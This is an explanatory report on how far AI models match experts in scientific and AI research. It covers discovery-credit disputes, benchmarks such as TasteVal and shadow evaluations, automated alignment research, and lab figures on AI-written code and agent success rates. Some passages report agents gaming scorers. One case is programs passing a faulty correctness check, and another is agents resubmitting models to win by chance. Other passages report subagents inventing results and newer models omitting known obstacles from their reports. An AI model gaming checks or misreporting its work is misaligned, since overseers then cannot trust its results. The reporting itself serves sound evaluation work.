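In these projects, people set the goals and designed the tests, and the agents did the programming. The report includes an admission that agents can't reliably judge whether their work is scientifically correct, which is more credible because OpenAI helped write the report. But the participants chose which projects to describe, so the report doesn't show how often such work succeeds.

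### Disputes over who made the discovery

A result can be correct even when the public account of who discovered it is wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems left by Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that he marked a problem as open when he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5's work was useful, since a forgotten proof in an obscure journal may be very hard to find, but it showed skill at searching the literature rather than at proving theorems.

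Anyone can make this mistake in good faith, because showing that no solution has been published is much harder than finding one that has. The best precaution is to have specialists search the literature before the announcement. Such a search was hardly necessary for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had been watching for a proof for generations.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because a model can help with a discovery after people have done most of the work. To determine how much Claude contributed, outsiders would need to see what information it had at the start and what it added.

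The same question applies to the Riemann proof. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He acknowledges that he hadn't mastered some of the mathematics and credits Claude with specific ideas, such as how long to make one chain of constructions. If this is accurate, Claude did work he could not have done himself at the time. But Claude might not have found the proof without him, because choosing the approach may have been the hardest part.

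Lean can't check this account. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and his announcement came a day after the company's shares began trading, as Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* points out. His employer's interest matters more for the division of credit, which relies on his own description, than for the truth of the theorem, where it hardly matters because outsiders have repeated the checks. Anthropic could make the account much more convincing by publishing his complete exchanges with Claude. It could also let other mathematicians give the same model a comparable problem without suggesting an approach.

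Companies seldom announce the problems that their models failed to solve. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would be a much more impressive record if the model had attempted 800 problems than if it had attempted 80,000. Failures don't invalidate the correct proofs, but they make the model less reliable and increase both the cost of each success and the time that people spend sorting good results from bad ones. AISI's report on Zero Energy is more informative in this respect because it gives the number of runs, the failures, the time and the price.

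### What would show broad superiority

Results like these show that AI, sometimes with substantial human help, can exceed what experts have achieved on particular problems. To show that models surpass experts at most professional work, researchers would first need a representative sample of that work. They could choose occupations at random, weighted by share of total wages, and then choose projects at random from each occupation's records. If companies or enthusiasts nominated the tasks, too many would probably suit the models.

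If the claim is about the whole economy, the sample must also include physical work. If 60% of all wages pay for work done on a computer, and models beat specialists in 70% of that work, then models would be better at 42% of all paid work. That is less than half, so it would not meet the standard of "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter.

The projects should run for their normal length, with real clients who can answer questions and change their minds. Each client would commission the same project from a specialist and from a model, pay for both, and choose between them without knowing which was which. Clients could recognize the model by how quickly it answers messages, so an intermediary could hold replies until both take about equally long to arrive.

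Clients would also need to report faults that appear after delivery. A contract may look excellent at first but cause a lawsuit a year later, and a building plan may contain a fault that only the builders notice. If models still won most comparisons once such faults were counted, and caused no more serious failures than the specialists did, it would be hard to deny that they were better at the work.

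To compare models with experts at discovery, independent scientists could publish a list of open problems in many fields before any model attempted them. Specialist teams and models would work on the same problems with comparable budgets, and both would have to report every failure. Other scientists would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. Such a contest would take years in fields that need laboratory experiments, and the models would improve in the meantime. The organisers could let developers enter newer models as they appeared, provided the earlier attempts still counted.

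## Can models do AI research in controlled tests?

AI research is easier to test than most sciences because the work happens on computers and its results can often be measured with a number, such as how fast a program runs or how many errors a new model makes. In 2024, METR built RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems with solutions scored by a program. It established the practice of giving AI agents and human experts the same problems and the same amount of time. Which side did better depended on the time limit. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

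Newer tests have since replaced RE-Bench. METR itself introduced a cost-based measure, the expenditure horizon, in July 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) cite it in *TasteVal* as evidence that agents are approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers at optimisation tasks, where the goal is to improve a fixed score. Their own benchmark separates choosing experiments from programming, while RE-Bench combines the two.

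### Improving a fixed score

The training-code task that Clark cited is purely an optimisation task. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and every version must pass the same correctness checks. Within a year, the speed-up achieved by Claude models rose from about 3 times to 52 times.

The 52-fold speed-up in the latest result depends heavily on how slow the code was to begin with, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Companies have presumably removed most of the obvious waste from the code they use for their largest training runs, so a model would speed that code up much less. The task also leaves out most of the decisions in a research project, so the result doesn't show that research as a whole now goes 52 times as fast.

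Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all start from the same code. Comparing them with a skilled person, who reaches 4 times, is also useful, but it covers only one working day, and the experts in RE-Bench did best when they had more time.

A fixed score also lets a system try thousands of ideas without supervision. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) starts from a working program. A language model proposes changes, an automatic test scores each new version, and the next round builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known 1969 method. It also made one component of Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That component must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total.

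Other systems apply this kind of search to AI agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents modify their own code. The system keeps new versions according to their scores on two programming tests. People designed the search, and parts of it stay fixed, so the agents improve themselves only within limits people set. The tests also limit what the search can achieve. One of them is SWE-bench, and if it rejects correct solutions, as OpenAI found in the widely used Verified version, the search may discard good agents.

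A search can also exploit mistakes in the scorer. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes low-level programs for Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed that some of these programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Outsiders reran the code and found that one program with a very large reported speed-up was about three times slower than the original. A memory-handling fault in the test software had let some programs avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana acknowledged the problem within days.

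This could have happened without anyone at Sakana intending it. A system that tries enough programs will probably find any loophole that raises the score, and its makers may mistake the result for a discovery. Extraordinary speed-ups therefore deserve more suspicion than modest ones, and outsiders should rerun the tests before anyone relies on the results. Outsiders could check Sakana's result quickly because the company had published its code.

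### Choosing the next experiment

Optimisation tasks mostly leave out what researchers call "research taste", which is judgement about matters such as which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn measure the last two. The model under test describes an experiment in words rather than writing code, and another agent, always Opus 4.8, carries it out on a single chip and reports the result. The model then plans the next experiment. It can continue until it has used 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours have passed.

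Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them, but they published a task they had decided not to use. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small model on. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts high-quality text, with each language counting equally. Because the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, the researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the Zulu text and how often to repeat it.

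For comparison, 24 human researchers worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and had experience directly related to their tasks. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline, which is more demanding than the median that ARC Prize uses.

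The main result is a ratio of computing times needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small. Fable 5.1 reached about 1.7, with an interval that includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts.

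An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the chips and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for a human run, most of which must have been salary. Opus 5.5 would probably do better with the same amount of money per run as the people had. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its runs cost 53% more and its estimated multiplier rose by 38%, although that gain could be due to chance.

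The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But their final score relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of a speed-up. The two measures can diverge because, when each further gain takes a lot of computing time, a slightly better researcher saves many hours. In an invented example, the expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, and a model always scores 0.05 higher. The model reaches 1.00 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 5% better.

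The multiplier matters more to a company that is short of chips, because it shows how much more the company could do with the same chips. The final score is more relevant to whether models can achieve things that experts can't.

The models won without original ideas. Another model classified 540 of their submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts' submissions had no new components either. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% adjusted known recipes, and 8% modified a method. The tasks apparently didn't require invention, so the result doesn't show that people are more inventive than the models.

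People were better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. The best people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

TasteVal is still much tidier than real research. Every task has a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, while researchers often have to invent their own measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring method in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt the harder versions, so it is also unclear whether hiding the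 scoring method hurts models more than people.

### Choosing what to work on

Models have done less well when they had to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their preferences with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs chance typically moves a score by about 5 points, so Fable 5 did only modestly better than guessing. However, agreement with researchers is an imperfect measure of judgment, because the proposals they prefer may fail.

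*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoids this problem by running every proposal. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments, and ranked them by how worthwhile they seemed. Another agent then tried to carry out all 415. Kanke deleted the results that came with each experiment and reran the evaluation on a fresh machine to guard against the kind of error that misled Sakana.

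AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the experiment each model had listed first. The models' ideas also overlapped a good deal. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix.

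One weakness is that two of the three auditors were among the six models that had proposed the experiments, and a model may favour ideas like its own. But such a bias would more easily explain why the auditors approved of so many experiments than why the rankings added so little.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), human reviewers compared agents' proposals with papers published that year, without being told which was which. They mostly rated the agents' proposals lower, and judged them to be AI-generated far more often than the papers. Blind tests of research ideas may therefore fail to hide who wrote them.

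### Two questions from unpublished papers

A complete research project combines these choices over days or months. The obvious way to test whether an agent can manage one is to submit its papers to a conference. Sakana did this with a different system, the AI Scientist-v2, and one of its three papers scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many cheaply produced papers and mention only the accepted ones.

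Kirgis, Narayanan and their colleagues instead developed what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The experiment described earlier, in which experts rejected two AI-written papers, was a shadow evaluation.

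One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it has seen before. Opus 4.8 worked on each question using OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had $3,000 for running costs, separate credit for chips, and access to the open web. It could create subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The organisers set a deadline of five days, then added a sixth day when the agents said what they would do with more time.

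The authors gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the paper on data tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the writing was almost impenetrable. The second agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

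The engineering went much better. The agents debugged rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to repair one fault in OpenClaw and later asked for clearer writing, but they did none of the research. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

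The logs show how the projects went wrong after that. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and never seriously changed course in the remaining days.

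Criticism didn't help much. A subagent that saw only the finished document, like a conference referee, rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a researcher might have started again. David Africa, a co-author, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

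Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though they could check the balance at any time and had received a rejection from their own reviewer. They also forgot instructions as the work went on. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

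### How much the rejections prove

Two projects is a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that had taken skilled people months. Much of the work at AI companies is more routine. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. The rejections are therefore evidence against the claim that agents can take over a whole research project, but hardly any evidence against the claim that agents make researchers faster.

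The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The AI reviewers provide a partial check, since the subagent had no information about the original papers and reached the same verdict. But it was never tested on a good paper, so it might have rejected anything. One of the external review tools had recommended accepting early drafts. The scores also fit the specific faults that the experts described, and other specialists can check those faults in the records that Kirgis and colleagues released.

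A more serious gap is the lack of a human control. The original researchers had much longer than six days, and their training runs used far more computing power. A team of good researchers might also have written a poor paper in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the experts objected to the quality of the experiments, not the number of them. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show what people would have achieved by the same deadline. The agents also had to submit a paper, whereas a researcher with disappointing results could have chosen not to write one.

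Some people suspected that OpenClaw had held Opus 4.8 back, so the team repeated the project on data tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Most of the same failures appeared. This agent also managed its money badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper. It improved on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding real data that had changed over time instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes.

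Neither model is the best available any more. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, nearly three times the 0.84 of Opus 4.8. Newer models also seem to stop early less often. Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 hours of computing in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Repeating the shadow evaluations with today's models would probably produce better experiments, but it might not produce a much better choice of direction, because Kanke's test used some of the newest models and their rankings still added little. AI as Normal Technology says the group plans to repeat the evaluations regularly and would like to include collaborators who disagree with it.

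### Ten alignment failures

Opus 4.8 did far better in a project that Anthropic's researchers published the same summer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to do alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel to find a way to train the behaviour out of a small model.

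Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests. The agents could see and build on each other's results, and they continued for up to 48 hours. The program disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, to prevent agents from making a model safer by making it useless.

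The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When an automated auditor put the models in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case. But the agents did not eliminate the failures. In later runs on flattery, for instance, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

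Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each idea could take up to eight hours to develop. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the people had to submit ideas without trying them, and they submitted 30, or about four per failure. The agents could test about 150 methods per failure and learn from the results. Even if the agents' methods were no better on average, the best of the roughly 154 would come from an agent about 97% of the time. The comparison therefore shows the value of trying many ideas cheaply, which is an advantage for anyone who wants the problem solved, but not that the agents had better ideas. At about $4 an hour each for the model, five agents could work for 48 hours for $960, excluding the chips, while one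 researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

In a comparison that is fairer to the agents, Chen and colleagues started 30 fresh runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. For failures with good tests and a large literature, the agents seem not to have needed a researcher to tell them where to begin, although people had chosen the failures and the tests.

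Anthropic had reported a similar result in April on a different problem, using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work. However, the agents' methods did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

A monitor also detected cheating by these agents in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the study of ten failures. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the cheating methods reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues reported none as a successful solution. They warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

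Since Opus 4.8 succeeded here and failed in the shadow evaluations, the difference must come mainly from the tasks. The alignment agents could use a score to check quickly whether a method worked, so they could fail 149 times and still succeed on the 150th attempt. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score and had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing result meant the idea was bad or they had tested it badly.

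Some alignment research can't be scored quickly, and some of its most important questions are hard even for people to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents working on these questions may produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust a model they shouldn't. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that existing tests can measure.

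Within those limits, agents may already help build models more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise that audit score, so the two versions of Opus may differ more in ordinary use.

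### Fifty questions and a human team

More shadow evaluations would show whether agents can do research without a ready-made score. *Into the Unknown* (2026) partly tests this with 15 open problems. For each one, a researcher proposes a direction for following up their own published paper and sets the conditions for success, and the agent has to write the next paper. Separate criteria cover honesty, such as whether every number in the paper appears in the agent's records. But automated judges grade the work, and the shadow evaluations showed that AI reviewers can differ widely over the same draft.

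A more decisive study could use 50 questions from unpublished papers in different areas of AI. An agent working alone and a team of two researchers would each have six days and the same chips to answer each question. The researchers could use agents for programming but would make all the research decisions. Since few people still doubt that agents can do the engineering, the study would test whether human judgement improves the result.

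An editor would then rewrite all the papers in the same style, because reviewers can often recognise AI writing. Specialists who had worked on neither version would grade them. The organisers would also include some of the original authors' papers without identifying them. If the graders rejected many of those, their other verdicts would deserve little trust. Two panels should grade every paper separately, because the NeurIPS committees often disagreed.

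Suppose the human teams produced 20 acceptable papers and the agents produced eight. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in a hundred. At the hourly rate in TasteVal, the human teams would cost about $570,000, assuming eight-hour days. The organisers would have to report every attempt, and they would need new questions for each generation of models, because the old papers would be public by then.

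If the agents matched the teams, it would be hard to argue that AI research still needs people to direct each project, though people would still have chosen the questions. If the teams did much better, that would show that human judgement still matters. If both failed almost every time, that would suggest six days is too short, so the rejections of the first two papers would be weak evidence about the agents.

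## What the laboratories report about AI in their own research

Controlled tests cover a few dozen tasks chosen in advance. AI companies also have records of the work their staff give to models every day, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures from these records. The figures describe real research, but most measure activity rather than results.

### Who writes the code

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code that a team has accepted into the shared version of its software, so the figure excludes discarded drafts.

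The share of code written by Claude doesn't account for difficulty. An engineer may spend a week on ten lines that fix an obscure fault in a training run, while a model may write a thousand lines of routine checks in a minute. The share also depends on who gets credit when an engineer plans a program in detail and Claude types it. Published figures differ too. The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while a headline in The Decoder put the share at over 90%.

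The difference matters when the share is combined with Anthropic's claim that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If AI writes 80% of that code, people write the other 20%, which is 1.6 times the old total. Engineers who hand most of their programming to an agent are unlikely to also write 60% more code themselves. At a share of 90%, they would write 0.8 times the old total, which is more plausible. Either the true share is well above 80% or the two figures count different code.

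The Next Web reports that a new bottleneck has formed at Anthropic because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, although AI writes more than 75% of its working code, a share not far below Anthropic's. A high share of AI-written code is therefore compatible with very different conclusions about speed. Pichai had good reason to call the share "meaningless" in October, although outsiders now have one less figure to assess this with. Brin's remark that month about the RSI treadmill can't replace the figure, because it would be true whether AI saved researchers a day or half a year.

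### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, is meant to measure work instead of code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without a person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "collaborates" at AL3, where it can do large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, where it needs only a high-level prompt and supervision.

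Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached AL5, the level at which Claude would find a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

The word "leads" suggests more authority than the definition requires. Under that definition, a Claude agent leads a task if it is told to "find out why this training run slowed down on Tuesday" and does so, even though a person noticed the slowdown and decided it was worth investigating.

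Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. This overstates the evidence, because the index measures who does the work, not how long it takes. A task that Claude leads could take longer than before if the supervisor has to send it back repeatedly.

The share can also rise while people do as much work as before. Suppose a team has 100 tasks a month and AI leads five of them. Agents then make it practical to add 30 quick analyses that the team would previously have skipped, and AI leads all 30. AI now leads 35 of 130 tasks, or 27%. The extra analyses may be useful, but people still do the same 95 tasks as before.

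Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. Written records probably overstate AI's share, because an agent leaves a trace of everything it does, while a researcher may abandon a bad idea without writing it down. The ratings may overstate it too. If Claude led 20% of the work and collaborated on another 70%, raters that misclassified one in twelve collaborative tasks as AI-led would report that Claude led about 26%.

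The February figure makes this second concern less serious. If the same raters had made the same mistake then, they would have put the AI-led share above 1% unless Claude was collaborating on less than about an eighth of the work. That is unlikely, because Anthropic already used Claude heavily. The exact share is doubtful, but Anthropic's staff almost certainly handed over many more whole tasks in August than in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods.

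### Agent-workdays and daily spending

OpenAI has published two reports. The first, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), mostly measures how much the company's researchers use coding agents. Its main unit is the agent-workday, or eight hours of an agent's running time. The research organisation used less than one agent-workday per human workday before June and 3.1 in mid-August. By October the ratio had reached 5.7, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By then, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16.

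Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns that 3.1 agent-workdays may sound like three additional researchers. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) points out that an agent can work for 24 hours while a person works for eight, so a single agent that never stops adds three agent-workdays a day. The August figure is therefore equivalent to about one such agent for each researcher, and the October figure to about two. The measure also counts running time regardless of what the agent achieves. An agent that watches a training run for 16 hours overnight adds two agent-workdays, even if a simple alarm would have been enough.

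Spending rose even faster than running time. OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices that outside customers pay:

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

At the October rate, the median researcher would use about $600,000 worth of agents in a year of 250 working days, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. Part of the increase may come from higher prices rather than more use, since Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, cost about 75% more per task than its predecessor. But the median quadrupled in about two months, which is more than a price rise of that size can explain.

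The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that "output for the typical research employee" had risen 124-fold since December. Nobody at OpenAI claims to do 124 times as much research. The article gives the figure while discussing how much people use agents, so "output" presumably means the text the agents produce.

The September report includes two measures that are closer to research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, and a researcher with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without any help from AI. The second measure, how often researchers ask colleagues for technical help, is more convincing because it reflects what they did rather than their opinions of AI. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels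 for getting technical help from other teams, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take their questions to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting also saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers apparently found it quicker to ask an agent than a colleague.

For the second report, *Research acceleration*, published in November, OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team of six with agents is worth the same as a team of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, assuming output is proportional to the number of people. The answer about computing power implies that agents are worth as much as a 43% increase in a team's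 supply of chips. Both estimates are far below the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's informal polls. They also rest on hypothetical questions, and researchers may offer to give up more in a survey than they would in practice.

In September, OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress would probably not rise as fast as these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. It also wrote that many employees have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". OpenAI gave no figure for the acceleration in either statement.

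### How often the agents succeed

The most useful figures in OpenAI's reports are its estimates of how often agents complete research tasks. In November, OpenAI reported that agents' unaided success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Successful work is much better evidence than running time, which also includes failed work, but it is harder to measure. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from records of researchers' sessions with agents whether each task had succeeded. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

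The task lengths are estimates as well. METR timed people doing its tasks, whereas OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed for work an agent had already attempted. If the estimates for similar work grew longer over the year, some easy tasks would have moved into the groups of longer tasks and raised the success rates there.

A more awkward problem is that agents write much of the record that a classifier reads. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A classifier that relied on such reports would count some failures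 as successes, and would do so more often as agents became better at making unfinished work sound complete.

Success also varies enormously with the type of work:

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

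Because of these differences, the overall rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate. In the invented example below, every task would take a person two to four hours, but some are easy for agents and others are hard.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50, of which 60% succeed | 50, of which 10% succeed | 35% |
| October, same agents, more easy tasks | 80, of which 60% succeed | 20, of which 10% succeed | 50% |
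| October, better agents, more hard tasks | 20, of which 80% succeed | 80, of which 20% succeed | 32% |

In the second row, the agents are no better than in March, yet the overall success rate rises by 15 points. In the third, they are better at every kind of task, but the overall rate falls because researchers trust them with harder work. To remove the effect of the changing task mix, the company could apply the new success rates to the March mix. The better agents would then score 50%, which could fairly be compared with the March rate to measure their improvement.

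OpenAI warns about this problem, and its own data suggest that it could either hide or exaggerate the agents' improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But between January and August, researchers also used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work that agents do best, which would exaggerate the improvement.

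A change in the mix of tasks probably can't explain the whole rise. The overall rate in March was 23%, and the latest agents achieve 25% at writing serving code, so they would have done slightly better even if every task that month had been serving code. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI's breakdown by type of work may include shorter and easier tasks. Still, doubling the rate without better agents would take a very large shift in what people delegate.

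Agents can be useful for a type of work even if they usually fail at it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its models, cutting serving costs by 20%, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Agents working alone succeed at this kind of programming only 25% of the time, but engineers can direct them, try several versions, measure each one and keep the fastest. With a billion weekly users, the savings from one good version could cover the cost of many failures.

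Such help is common on longer tasks. In OpenAI's September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The interventions don't contradict this claim, because the definition allows for human direction. But the definition sets no success rate, so it is hard to imagine a result that would have shown OpenAI had missed the goal.

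### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its specialists where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from, and they said the ideas were still mostly human, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Researchers in safety and in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant, credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage, said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

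Researchers may not judge accurately where an idea came from. Someone who reads an agent's list of 20 suggestions and pursues one could later remember the idea as their own, or could credit the agent with something from a paper they had both read. The answers are also about the past, since the ideas behind a model released in September must have arisen months earlier, when OpenAI's agents were considerably weaker.

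Token counts are consistent with the interviews. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced for researchers. But a data-processing program takes thousands of lines, while a recommendation to abandon it takes only one sentence, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a good deal of it.

The employees also think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. This fits the controlled tests, in which models were weak at picking worthwhile research. One pre-training researcher thought people's advantage in recognising good ideas might not last long.

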